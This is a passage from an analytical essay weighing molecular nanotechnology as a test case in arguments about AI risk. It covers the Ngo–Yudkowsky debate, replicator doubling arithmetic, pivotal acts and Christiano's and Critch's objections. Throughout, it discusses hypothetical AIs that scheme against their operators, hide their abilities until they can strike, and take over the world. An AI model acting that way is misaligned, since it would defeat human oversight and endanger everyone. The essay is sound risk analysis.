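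But many AI systems are narrow. Chess programs beat everyone but can't do anything else, and AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes without any notion of a person. So the question is whether designing nanotechnology takes a narrow system or a general one. Ngo asked what the relevant differences were between solving protein folding and designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be crucial. He said that if the problems did not differ in kind, people could perhaps just use AlphaFold 3, which did not exist yet, and it would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe that. He thought anyone who could explain specifically why no AI nanoengineer existed yet would see that the work involved different kinds of thinking, but he did not say what they were.

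The comparison with cars works only when we already know that the difference between two tasks is superficial, so it can't settle this. Everyone knows that a car's paint doesn't affect how to drive it. But Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about whether designing a molecular gear and deceiving a laboratory technician differ only superficially. Those tasks might require different skills, as driving a car and selling one do.

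Yudkowsky and Ngo each thought ignorance was misleading the other. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know the mechanisms behind two abilities imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo said that such people also lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

### Knowing a lot and wanting little

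Even if the abilities do carry over, an AI that can drive a blue car may not want to. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his original comparison, saying you could try to align a system that can drive blue cars so that it refuses to. The red-car argument is therefore about what an AI could do, and a further argument is needed to show what it would try to do.

In an essay hosted by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A false belief leads to failed predictions in any subject, so training keeps correcting it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to match what the trainers wanted in every case they tested. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and for a long time their behaviour fitted that aim fairly well. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception. Their abilities extended far beyond the conditions in which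 they evolved, but their behaviour stopped fitting the aim.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI's restraint will survive a move from safe training tasks to nanotechnology, but it doesn't show that the AI will acquire plans of its own for the world. If goals carry over poorly, a system interested only in molecules might stay that way.

Ngo had something close to this in mind in 2021. He thought developers might build AIs that were much better than people at understanding the world but "significantly less agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue large aims over long periods. He argued that people seek power partly because they evolved in tribes where doing so was an advantage, whereas evolution did very little to make them good at science. A network trained on scientific questions would not share that history, so he expected it to be much easier to build an AI as good at science as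 Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world. Developers could also keep the training tasks short, since an AI trained only on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a month.

Yudkowsky agreed that there was a broad sense in which this was literally true, and thought Ngo was overestimating how far it went. He had several replies:

- Calling something an intellectual problem doesn't make it harmless, because every output has effects in the world. It makes no obvious difference whether an AI sends DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.
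- A limit on attention may not hold. He recalled a language model, Transformer-XL, whose developers trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and found that it could handle about 4,000.
- A little scheming is enough. Ngo had wondered whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI designing nanosystems and spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal.

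Ngo also described an AI that makes plans only for hypothetical situations. It would reason about how to reach a goal without using that reasoning to get anything for itself. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such an AI would be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical, they would have the dangerous planner without changing the AI internally. Soares pointed out that this AI still only writes plans down and doesn't act on them. Yudkowsky conceded the difference, but said that one line of code could remove it.

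These replies work well against the view that a label or a text box is a safeguard, but they do less to show that training will produce an AI with large aims. Bensinger gives a reason to expect such aims in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He argues that new science is so hard that an AI doing it must be ruthlessly selective about which thoughts to pursue, and that it will be harder to stop an AI that is strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about everything else. That's plausible, but it is a guess about psychology, and people who are ruthlessly efficient at mathematics are not noticeably more dangerous than others.

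In their next session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether "consequentialism" was too neat to predict real systems. Ngo compared it with the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself, which Yudkowsky had stressed in 2008. Deep learning had since produced powerful AI without such self-improvement. Ngo thought that the first AIs to surpass people might likewise have only some of the structure that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky answered that his old argument about self-improvement had been right, but that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that, in that case, the argument had relied on a hidden premise that nothing else would make it irrelevant, and that the argument about consequentialism relied on a hidden premise too. Yudkowsky accepted that people should state such premises explicitly.

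He never claimed to have proved his view. In the first conversation he said he didn't know how to convey it without exercises he had not managed to invent. That may be true, but it gives a doubter little reason to agree. He also counted Ngo's hope among the more plausible miracles. Ngo hoped for a nanoengineer made from huge numbers of shallow patterns that never learns enough to see the larger picture with people in it. In the later session he put the chance that any miracle would save us at less than 10%, largely because nobody seemed ready to take advantage of one.

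Soares thought much of the disagreement depended on whether AI that isn't frightening could end the period of danger. In 2021 he was putting almost no effort into aligning systems like GPT-3, because he expected them neither to kill nor to save anyone. Today's leading models descend from such systems, but their developers also reward them for finishing long tasks, which is the opposite of the training Ngo proposed. An AI that understands a great deal but wants very little may be possible, but companies have a strong reason to build something else, because an AI that can finish long tasks by itself is worth more.

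## The view that its unproven physics makes it misleading

Yudkowsky's case assumes that molecular nanotechnology is possible and that a clever enough designer could invent it. Some people whose jobs involve working with atoms doubt both. The clearest early statement came from leplen (2013), whose LessWrong post *For FAI* asks whether the example is "putting our best foot forward". (FAI is friendly AI, an older name for AI whose goals are good for people.) leplen was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, which uses computers to predict how materials behave, and agreed that superhuman AI would be powerful and hard to control but objected to the nanotechnology example.

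leplen made four separate claims:

- The technology may be impractical for reasons that no amount of intelligence can remove.
- Adding it to a story about AI makes the story less probable, even though it sounds more concrete.
- It costs the argument credibility with physicists.
- An AI could take control by ordinary means anyway.

These don't stand or fall together. Nanotechnology might work perfectly well and still put physicists off, for example.

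### Whether intelligence is what's missing

leplen found it hard to believe that the only reason nobody can make an assembler from a few bottles of mail-order chemicals is that "we're just not smart enough". Moving single atoms means working against strong bonds, and the equations that predict how atoms behave become much harder to solve with every atom. leplen compared the job to making any LEGO structure you like by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The blindfold was there because measuring the atoms tends to disturb them.

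The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses nearly the same picture, but only for ordinary chemistry, which mechanosynthesis is supposed to replace. Another commenter objected similarly in 2013 that leplen had confused the difficulty of building the first assembler with what a working one could do. That's fair, but an AI that starts with mail-order chemicals still has to build the first one. Control over the placement of atoms has also improved a little since 2013. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* reports that researchers at CBN Nano Technologies put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon, succeeding in 84% to 97% of attempts, depending on the step.

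One reply to leplen was that living cells show molecular machines are possible. A biologist in the thread agreed, but thought cells counted against Drexler's designs. Cells build nearly everything by stringing together a few dozen standard parts. They make errors at every step, use a lot of energy just to hold themselves together, and work in water, with loose molecules bumping into each other. The biologist thought these traits were a good guide to what molecular machines can be like, and that such machines probably wouldn't look much like the ones in *Nanosystems*.

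Someone else pointed to a jet flying overhead as evidence that birds are far from the limit of flight. Some of the biologist's examples also seemed to be accidents of history; cells work in water, for instance, because life began there. The biologist answered that jets rely on petroleum and heavy industry, which birds don't have. Artificial molecular systems might beat biology in the same way, with electric power and parts made elsewhere, but the biologist still expected their chemistry to be "more statistical" than precise.

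By this point neither of them denied that molecular technology might go well beyond biology, but they still disagreed about whether it would be rigid and exact. That disagreement matters for a test case because designing a soft machine that assembles itself in water is a different job from designing a diamond gear, and may take a different kind of thinking.

### The conjunction fallacy

leplen suspected that people added nanotechnology to stories about AI to make them sound more plausible. Details can have that effect, although they can only make a story less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI takes over the world, and that three in ten such takeovers would involve nanotechnology. The chance of a takeover with nanotechnology is then 3%. In general, the probability of A and B together is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second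 number can't be more than one, so the combination can't be more probable than A alone. People who judge it more probable are committing the conjunction fallacy.

Experts can also judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average, though every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, just as nanotechnology gives them an explanation of how a computer program could get physical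 power.

One commenter thought leplen was being unfair, saying that Yudkowsky and others mentioned nanotechnology only because they thought an AI was likely to use it. Another had always read Yudkowsky as saying that an AI would find some powerful technology, and wrote, "There are a dozen of those, MNT [molecular nanotechnology] is just one example". Someone who says this isn't committing the fallacy. Specifying that an AI will take over using nanotechnology adds a condition, but allowing for something equally strong as an alternative can only make the prediction more probable.

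So leplen's charge applies to someone who presents the mail-order story as a forecast, and to a listener who hears it as one, but not to someone who offers it in answer to "But what could a computer actually do to us?" The less likely the technology is to work, though, the weaker that answer is.

However, if nanotechnology is one example among a dozen, it is less useful as a test, because the other eleven may require quite different kinds of thinking.

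### Taking control without new physics

leplen was "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take over by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies. It would only have to be somewhat more clever and motivated than an ordinary human leader. If so, stories about AI takeover can leave out nanotechnology altogether.

A commenter called this parochial, arguing that manipulation seems easy to us and chemistry seems hard because humans evolved to manipulate each other, and that an AI might find the opposite. leplen replied that an AI programmed by humans would probably think in a fairly human way, relative to all possible minds. That was a guess in 2013, but it looks more plausible now that the leading models learn so much from human writing.

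But elections can't replace nanotechnology in every argument. Yudkowsky likes nanosystems as a task because designing them requires comparatively little attention to people, while rigging an election requires close attention to them. leplen's election example may better explain how people could lose to an AI, but it doesn't help determine whether an AI could do something big enough to save the world while thinking mainly about molecules.

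### If nobody knows how, nobody knows what it takes

leplen was mostly asking whether the example persuades people. The same doubts about the physics also lead to an objection to Yudkowsky's inference about minds, which goes like this:

1. To know what kind of thinking a task requires, we have to know something about how it could be done.
2. Nobody knows how to make molecular nanotechnology.
3. So nobody knows what kind of thinking would make it, or whether that thinking would have to be goal-directed.
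4. An example can support a general rule only if we know that the rule holds in the example.
5. So nanotechnology can't support the rule that world-changing tasks take goal-directed thinking.

Chess shows why this is plausible. In 1950, many people would have said that beating the world champion required something like a human grasp of strategy, but a machine later did it largely by calculating enormous numbers of moves. People misjudged the thinking required because they misjudged the method, even though they knew the rules of the game.

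Researchers know a little about how to make molecular nanotechnology. Laboratories can place a few atoms, and Drexler has designs for some of the finished parts. But nobody has worked out how to get from one to the other, and most of the inventing would happen there.

Yudkowsky could reply that he doesn't need to know the path because he is arguing from the result. In Shah's summary, plans that rewrite the world are consequentialist in the sense that consequentialist planning is the simplest way to get them. But calling one way the simplest requires comparing it with the others, which is hard when nobody has found any way that works. The comparison is harder still if the real method turns out to be a long series of dull laboratory improvements.

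### Putting limits on the difficulty

The best answer to this objection is that we can often tell how hard a search is without knowing what it will find. Someone who has forgotten the code to a four-digit lock still knows that 10,000 tries will open it. A protein 100 amino acids long, made from the usual 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. A machine that had tested a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁹. If working designs are at all rare, nobody will find one by trying sequences blindly, and any method that does find one must be very good at ruling out failures.

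*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues for estimates of this general kind. It complains that people have thought hard about how capable AIs may become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be for them. One of its examples is the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AIs to develop things like "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of starting to invent technologies. The paper proposes defining one technology precisely, making explicit assumptions about the AIs (such as their number, speed and equipment), and then estimating how long they would take to develop it.

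People have worked out what a technology could do before anyone had built it. In 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could push a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder couldn't. He didn't have to know how to build the engine. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a full list of such predictions might have a much worse record.

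Using molecular nanotechnology as a test case also helps answer the objection that superintelligence is too strange to reason about. If we could show that a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, would build it within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs could do it too, however they think.

This refutes the claim that we can know nothing about what nanotechnology would take, but it isn't enough to justify the inference about goals. Epoch AI's imaginary experts would set an upper limit on the ability required. They might well be goal-directed, as human experts are, but their success would show only that such workers are enough, not that a narrower system would fail.

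The protein calculation has a similar gap. It shows that a successful search must be selective, but natural selection was selective enough to produce the ribosome without having goals. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that evolution had billions of years, and he would probably be right that anything faster would have to predict which designs will work. But a system could make excellent predictions about molecules without having goals, and his original disagreement with Ngo was about whether such a system would stop at prediction.

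Not knowing the route to nanotechnology doesn't show that the AI would be safe, either. A commenter on *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving an AI "basically just physics and chemistry" to design nanosystems with, and says it "would not necessarily be agential or risky". The commenter is right to qualify the claim with "necessarily", since such an AI could still be either. For now, nanotechnology is a reasonable way to picture how much ability a world-changing task might take, but it is poor evidence about what that ability would be like.

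### Credibility

leplen had grown to trust LessWrong before running into its nanotechnology stories, and thought that meeting them first would have made the whole movement look like soft science fiction. Yudkowsky replied in the thread that there was plenty of physics behind the idea and recommended *Nanosystems*. leplen answered that the matter might be settled in his mind but wasn't in his audience's. Yudkowsky disliked this change of subject. He thought that someone who calls an idea unsupported, and then hears about the support, should admit the mistake before complaining about bad publicity. leplen said that publicity had been the point all along, and didn't accept that Drexler's work was massive support.

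A physicist's discomfort with nanotechnology is evidence about what persuades physicists, but only weak evidence about physics unless the physicist can point to a specific error in *Nanosystems*. leplen hadn't read the book at that stage. Still, leplen was right that anyone who brings a disputed technology into an argument that doesn't need it has to defend the technology too. Another commenter thought nanotechnology was worth including anyway, because it gives people an obvious picture of how a mere computer could do without humanity. Nobody had measured whether that benefit outweighed the harm of adding a second dispute.

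Now that Drexler's and Kurzweil's dates have passed, critics also use nanotechnology to cast doubt on fears about AI. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams* (2026), recalls that in 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted to limit research because he feared that tiny robots might take the world apart. Ball compares that fear of "grey goo" with today's fear of superintelligent AI, and warns readers not to let Silicon Valley trick them again. leplen had worried that nanotechnology would make AI risk look silly by association. Ball goes further and treats its failure to arrive as a reason to doubt the next alarm. This is a weak argument about AI, which has made enormous progress while nanotechnology hasn't, but it probably reflects how the example now sounds to many scientifically literate people. Richard Jones, the physicist who doubts that politics held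 nanotechnology back, is just as unsympathetic. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, he reviews a book about Silicon Valley's hopes for the future and endorses its verdict that some very powerful men hold beliefs that are "frankly unhinged".

People who stop believing in the technology can still respect the work that proposed it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was convinced, but had stopped believing in its vision by 2004. In July 2026, Shalizi wrote that molecular technology has kept improving in wetter and messier ways than Drexler imagined, and doesn't think this is because scientists were too stupid or stubborn to follow him. Yet Shalizi still strongly recommends the book as a model of serious speculation, says it was "not a crazy idea to pursue", and thinks that without it real nanotechnology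 would have come later or not at all.

Dropping the example might win over someone like leplen, who already accepted the rest of the argument, but probably not Ball. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written for Prospect later in 2026, he objects that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, that its idea of general intelligence is scientifically meaningless, and that talk of extinction helps its leaders present themselves as geniuses.

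## The view that its power and speed make it misleading

Even if leplen was wrong about the physics and somebody does build molecular nanotechnology, its power and speed might make it a misleading test case. A person or an AI with one working free-living replicator would need no factories, staff, investors or customers. The machine would make more machines, and everybody else might find out only when there were too many to stop. Hardly any technology has given one inventor that much power with so little warning, so a conclusion that depends on these features may not apply to anything else.

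### Eighty doublings

A population that keeps doubling grows from a mass m to a mass M in log₂(M/m) doublings. Suppose someone releases a trillionth of a gram of replicators, about the weight of one bacterium, and wants a million tonnes. That is 10²⁴ times the starting mass, or just under 80 doublings, which would take less than four days at one doubling an hour and nearly seven years at one a month.

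The other assumptions matter much less than the doubling time. Starting with a thousand times as much machinery saves only about ten doublings, and so does needing only a thousandth as much at the end. Lengthening the doubling time from an hour to a month makes the whole process about 720 times longer.

| Doubling time | A trillionth of a gram to a million tonnes | One tonne to a million tonnes | Effect of a one-day head start |
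|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3 days 8 hours | 20 hours | 17 million times as much |
| Day | 80 days | 20 days | Twice as much |
| Week | 18 months | 20 weeks | 10% more |
| Month | 6 years 8 months | 20 months | 2% more |
| Year | 80 years | 20 years | 0.2% more |

The third column shows how long people would have to respond if they first noticed the machines when their total mass reached one tonne. A tonne spread thinly over the planet might be easy to miss. The last column compares two rivals with equally good replicators. If both rivals' replicators double every d hours and one rival starts L hours earlier, that rival has 2^(L/d) times as many as the other for as long as both keep growing.

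In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a lead of "mere months" could plausibly destroy every competitor, human or artificial. They are thinking of factories that double every hour, which they consider a conservative figure based on Drexler's calculations. They also cite Freitas's calculation that replicators living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in under three days. At those speeds, a lead of months is far more than enough. But if the machines doubled once a month, a three-month lead would give their owner only eight times as much machinery as the next group. That's a large advantage, but it might not be enough to beat a world that already has armies and factories.

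Real replicators also don't keep doubling at their best rate. If algae kept doubling once a day, the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in under five months. But the water runs short of nutrients, or something eats the algae. Diamond machines might be inedible, but a cubic metre of air contains only about a fifth of a gram of carbon, so they would have to gather their material from a very large volume. Nobody knows how fast a free-living replicator would double in the open, and the impression that nanotechnology would be decisive depends mostly on that rate.

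### How fast other inventions spread

Most inventions have spread only as fast as people could build them, pay for them and learn to use them. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and about sixty years later steam supplied British industry with only about as much power as water did. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and about four decades passed before half of American homes had electricity. Smartphones spread much faster, reaching half of American adults about six years after the first iPhone.

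Steam power helped cause the industrial revolution, the benchmark for transformative AI, but gave its inventor very little control over what happened next. Although Watt could use his patent to sue rival engine-makers until 1800, he couldn't decide who would industrialize.

The atomic bomb came much closer to being decisive. The United States used it three weeks after the first test, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in 1949. The Americans didn't stop the Soviet Union from building it, partly because bombs were slow to make. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States had only about a dozen. A stockpile that doubled every week would have given it very different options.

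Perhaps the closest precedent for a fast replicator is a computer worm. One worm, Slammer, had the speed of the replicators in nanotechnology stories but almost none of their leverage. In January 2003 this 376-byte program began copying itself between computers that ran a Microsoft database. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every eight and a half seconds, and the worm reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It clogged networks and put some cash machines out of action, but it then ran out of new machines to infect, and a patch already existed.

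Killing people quickly isn't enough for leverage either. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* ("TAI" is transformative AI) discusses Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody falls over dead within the same second. It points out that making the other side lose is not the same as winning, and that an AI that did this to a society like ours would probably doom itself. If it ran on today's power stations and chip factories, it would soon lose them because nobody would be left to run them. Self-replicating factories would solve this problem because they could serve as both a weapon and a new industrial base, whereas an engineered plague would be only a weapon. So nanotechnology is unusual even among technologies that could kill everyone.

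AI may spread faster than steam did, since it could speed up both invention and manufacture, and software is much easier to copy than an engine. But this history shows that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone a sudden, decisive advantage.

### Choosing examples by their power

Someone who wanted to know how people become rich could interview only those who became rich overnight. They would meet a lot of lottery winners and heirs, but nobody who had spent thirty years building a business, and they might conclude that wealth has nothing to do with work.

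People may be making the same mistake when they look for tasks that would end the AI race in one move. Any such task must be powerful enough to overrule every government and company that wants to keep racing, so an AI that can do it can probably overrule them for its own purposes too. It is therefore unsurprising that every task on the list takes a dangerous AI. The list provides very little evidence about AI that changes the world through thousands of smaller gains that wouldn't put anyone in charge, such as better batteries, cheaper medicines and faster software.

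Yudkowsky replies that he chose powerful tasks on purpose. In *AGI Ruin*, he says that anyone who just wants a harmless object could try a sponge, but that building one would not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He says the same about having GPT-4 improve public debate by posting well-argued comments on Twitter, which he thinks would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone either.

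If he is right that nothing weaker would work, the selection is fair. Heart transplants are a very good test for a surgeon who is about to perform one, even though they are a poor guide to what most doctors do. Similarly, if only a decisive act can prevent disaster, we should want to know what sort of AI can carry one out, and it doesn't matter that most useful work is nothing like such an act.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a pivotal act is needed, which can't be settled by the chemistry of nanotechnology. Two people could agree on what kind of AI could invent replicators and still disagree about whether the example is fair or misleading.

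### Christiano's disagreements

Paul Christiano (2022), an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's essay with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He sees a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thinks the world could become unrecognizable within years, or even months, of feeling the first large effects of AI.

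He rejects the idea that nanotechnology would arrive in a world otherwise like ours. He says this might happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI, but he expects that by the time an AI can overpower everyone with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have advanced human research enormously. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training weeds out any system that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to strike, so we should see slightly less impressive inventions first.

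This is a good objection to the usual story, since a replicator would have much less leverage in a world with advanced defences. But it doesn't rule out a decisive lead. If the last step to a working replicator is short and the machines double every hour, a rival only a day behind has already lost. Yudkowsky also argues in *AGI Ruin* that some problems may first appear when an AI can see a way to kill and replace its programmers. A series of harmless inventions would not reveal those problems.

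Christiano also calls the whole notion of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive:

- They could advance alignment research.
- They could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is.
- They could use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already secured the world's computers and taken the most profitable work, a newcomer will find less to seize.

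One reply is that all this might still not stop the least careful laboratory. If attacking is much easier than defending, a single bad AI could defeat a world full of well-behaved ones of equal ability. Christiano's answer works best if growth is slow enough for defenders to react, so the doubling time matters here too.

Christiano's political objection is harder to answer. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory acquires overwhelming force and then uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same force would let the laboratory dictate terms to everyone, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky badly underestimates how strongly they would respond. He admits that winning such a restriction through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is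 far more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is.

Yudkowsky could point out that Christiano's own list of agreements says stopping people from building powerful AI would take a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious. That is a reason to doubt the political route, but not to prefer one that requires both solving alignment and succeeding at a secret takeover.

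The two also disagree about how an AI would learn to build nanotechnology. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can train an AI through a million failed attempts to build it. Christiano thinks early systems will learn smaller tasks with quicker feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that at first involve many people. One commenter tentatively took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI trained on weak tasks will either be too weak for nanotechnology or have learned something so general that it kills us when we ask it for nanotechnology. On that reading, Yudkowsky still doesn't address Christiano's proposal, in which the project as a whole is capable enough to build nanotechnology but no single part has to be.

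### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to the plan itself. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he says he has met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. The laboratory might hack into competitors, send tiny robots to destroy chips, or threaten to do so.

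He argues that merely intending this would do harm long before anyone had the technology. Such a laboratory would need staff who could tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its own people would start to suspect each other as the team grew. Competitors would learn of the plan from former staff, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the laboratory did get a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use the AI quickly, before someone could stop it.

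Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably cause it. He denies that the first laboratory must therefore stop them itself. He thinks the laboratory will probably develop abilities on the way to AGI that influential outsiders didn't believe were possible. It can show these abilities to those outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. He agrees that humanity should have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build it.

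Some commenters thought he had misunderstood the people he was criticizing, who hadn't overlooked governments but were much more pessimistic than he was about persuading them. One wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Other critics pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though everybody knows what a plague is and far less money depends on this research than on AI.

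Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguishes the result from the way people bring it about. A "pivotal process" would spread the work among many states and companies, which might each install part of an "AI immune system" that includes a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters to shut down rogue AI. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing weak enough to be safe could do the whole job alone. Yudkowsky concludes that we have to align something powerful, while Critch sees a reason not to give the whole job to one actor.

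Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He said he used "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He asked who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. These are fair questions, and Critch had admitted that his example needed a lot more detail. But Yudkowsky is not in a strong position to complain about vagueness, because he has never named the act he would actually choose.

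Bensinger was happy for people to look for pivotal processes but didn't want them to treat pivotal acts as villainous. He argued that even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, making the subject taboo means giving up in those cases. He also worried that every extra participant would slow down the most careful project while the careless ones caught up. Another commenter replied that looking for single dramatic acts has a drawback too, because people stop considering modest measures that might add up, such as a process that persuades a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

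Critch has the better argument about what a laboratory should plan, since the harm he describes begins immediately and the benefit depends on a long chain of successes. That doesn't prove a pivotal process will be available. MIRI itself now puts much of its effort into persuasion; according to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, it changed strategy in 2024 and has since worked to inform policymakers and the public. MIRI may well think success is unlikely, but an agreement among governments to stop would end the race without nanomachines.

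### Difficulty, effect and danger

People who reason from nanotechnology often treat the difficulty of the invention, the size of its effect and the danger of the inventor as a single quantity. All three are extreme in the usual nanotechnology scenario, but in other cases one is often high while another is low.

Physicists worked for decades to detect gravitational waves and succeeded in 2015, with instruments that could register a change in length much smaller than a proton. The experiment was among the hardest in experimental science, but it gave nobody power over anyone else. A solution of sugar and salt in clean water, which a parent can mix in a kitchen, has saved tens of millions of people from dying of diarrhoea. Thomas Midgley was only trying to stop engines from knocking and to make refrigerators safer, but his leaded petrol and the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer did enormous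 damage.

The doubling calculation shows that nanotechnology's effect is also a poor measure of the thinking behind the design, because much of the effect comes from exponential growth. If some fact about chemistry meant that the best possible replicator doubled once a month instead of once an hour, finding its design might take just as much ingenuity. But an inventor with the same abilities and goals could no longer conquer the world in a week.

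Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a design for a replicator is not yet a pivotal act, and that the AI to worry about is one that plans how to use the replicator against opposition. But then the evidence of danger comes mainly from that plan, and the difficulty of inventing the machines adds much less. An AI with no interest in power might design the replicator, and the AI's owners might be the ones who use the replicator to take over.

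## The view that the argument does not need it

Some people who worry about AI can concede every objection to nanotechnology, because they regard it as only an illustration of how AI could do harm. In the same way, if a locksmith warns that a burglar could get in through the skylight and the skylight is sealed, the burglar could still try the doors and windows.

Yudkowsky and Soares take this view in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but they write that this guess "isn't critical" to the book's argument. The AI in the takeover story, in the second part of the book, has no general ability to build things atom by atom, whether with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They think a real superintelligence would probably have an overwhelming technological advantage, but they left that advantage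 out of the story because they think an AI could win without it.

They make two claims here. The weaker one is that if nanotechnology doesn't work, some equally powerful technology probably will. They point out that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions, so the fact that nobody can name the alternative today doesn't prove much. The stronger claim is that people would lose to a superintelligence even if no single technology could immediately decide the contest. leplen, who said much the same in 2013, doubted the chemistry and could accept either claim. But only the stronger claim will persuade someone who doubts that any AI could invent a decisive weapon mostly by thinking.

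### A worked example

How much the argument weakens without nanotechnology depends on what other options an AI would have and whether they would fail for the same reason. Suppose a very capable AI wants to take over and has four possible routes: nanotechnology, an engineered plague, an army of robots, and persuading people to hand over power. Each has a 30% chance of being open, meaning that it would work if the AI tried it. All the probabilities here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

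If the routes are independent, the chance that all four are closed is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one is open is 76%. Without nanotechnology, it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The difference is the chance that nanotechnology is open and the other three are closed. Its share of the total would range from tiny, if the other routes were almost certain to work, to nearly all, if they were hopeless.

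Claims like this are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough to make them true. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger also makes a disjunctive argument that AI could quickly overtake human scientists, since an advantage in either speed or mathematics alone might be enough.

But the different routes to a takeover may all fail for the same reason. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three practical questions that it describes as neglected: whether more brainpower can greatly speed up research, how hard it is to build new kinds of weapons, and whether an AI could manipulate large groups of people. If more brainpower can't speed up research much, then nanotechnology, new plagues and better robots will all be slow to arrive.

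Suppose that all four routes work only if an AI can replace most trial and error with thought, because otherwise its failed attempts would give it away. Say there is a 40% chance that it can, and that each route then has a 75% chance of being open. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is open falls to about 40%. Leaving nanotechnology off the list now barely changes that chance.

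Alternatively, the other three routes might share a weakness that nanotechnology lacks, such as relying on human factories and power stations. If those three share a cause of failure, with the same probabilities as before, and nanotechnology keeps an independent 30% chance of success, leaving nanotechnology out lowers the total from 58% to 39%.

| Assumption | All four routes | Nanotechnology left out | Nanotechnology known to fail |
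|---|---|---|---|
| All routes independent | 76% | 66% | 66% |
| All four share a cause of failure | 40% | 39% | 14% |
| Only the other three share one | 58% | 39% | 39% |

The last column shows that leaving nanotechnology out of the argument is different from learning that it would fail. If all four routes depend on the AI replacing trial and error with thought, the failure of one is evidence that it can't. The chance that it can drops from 40% to about 14%, and the other routes become less likely too. If nanotechnology failed only because of some quirk in the chemistry of carbon, the other routes would be unaffected. So someone who says nanotechnology "was only an example" still has to consider why it might fail.

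### Overpowering people by other means

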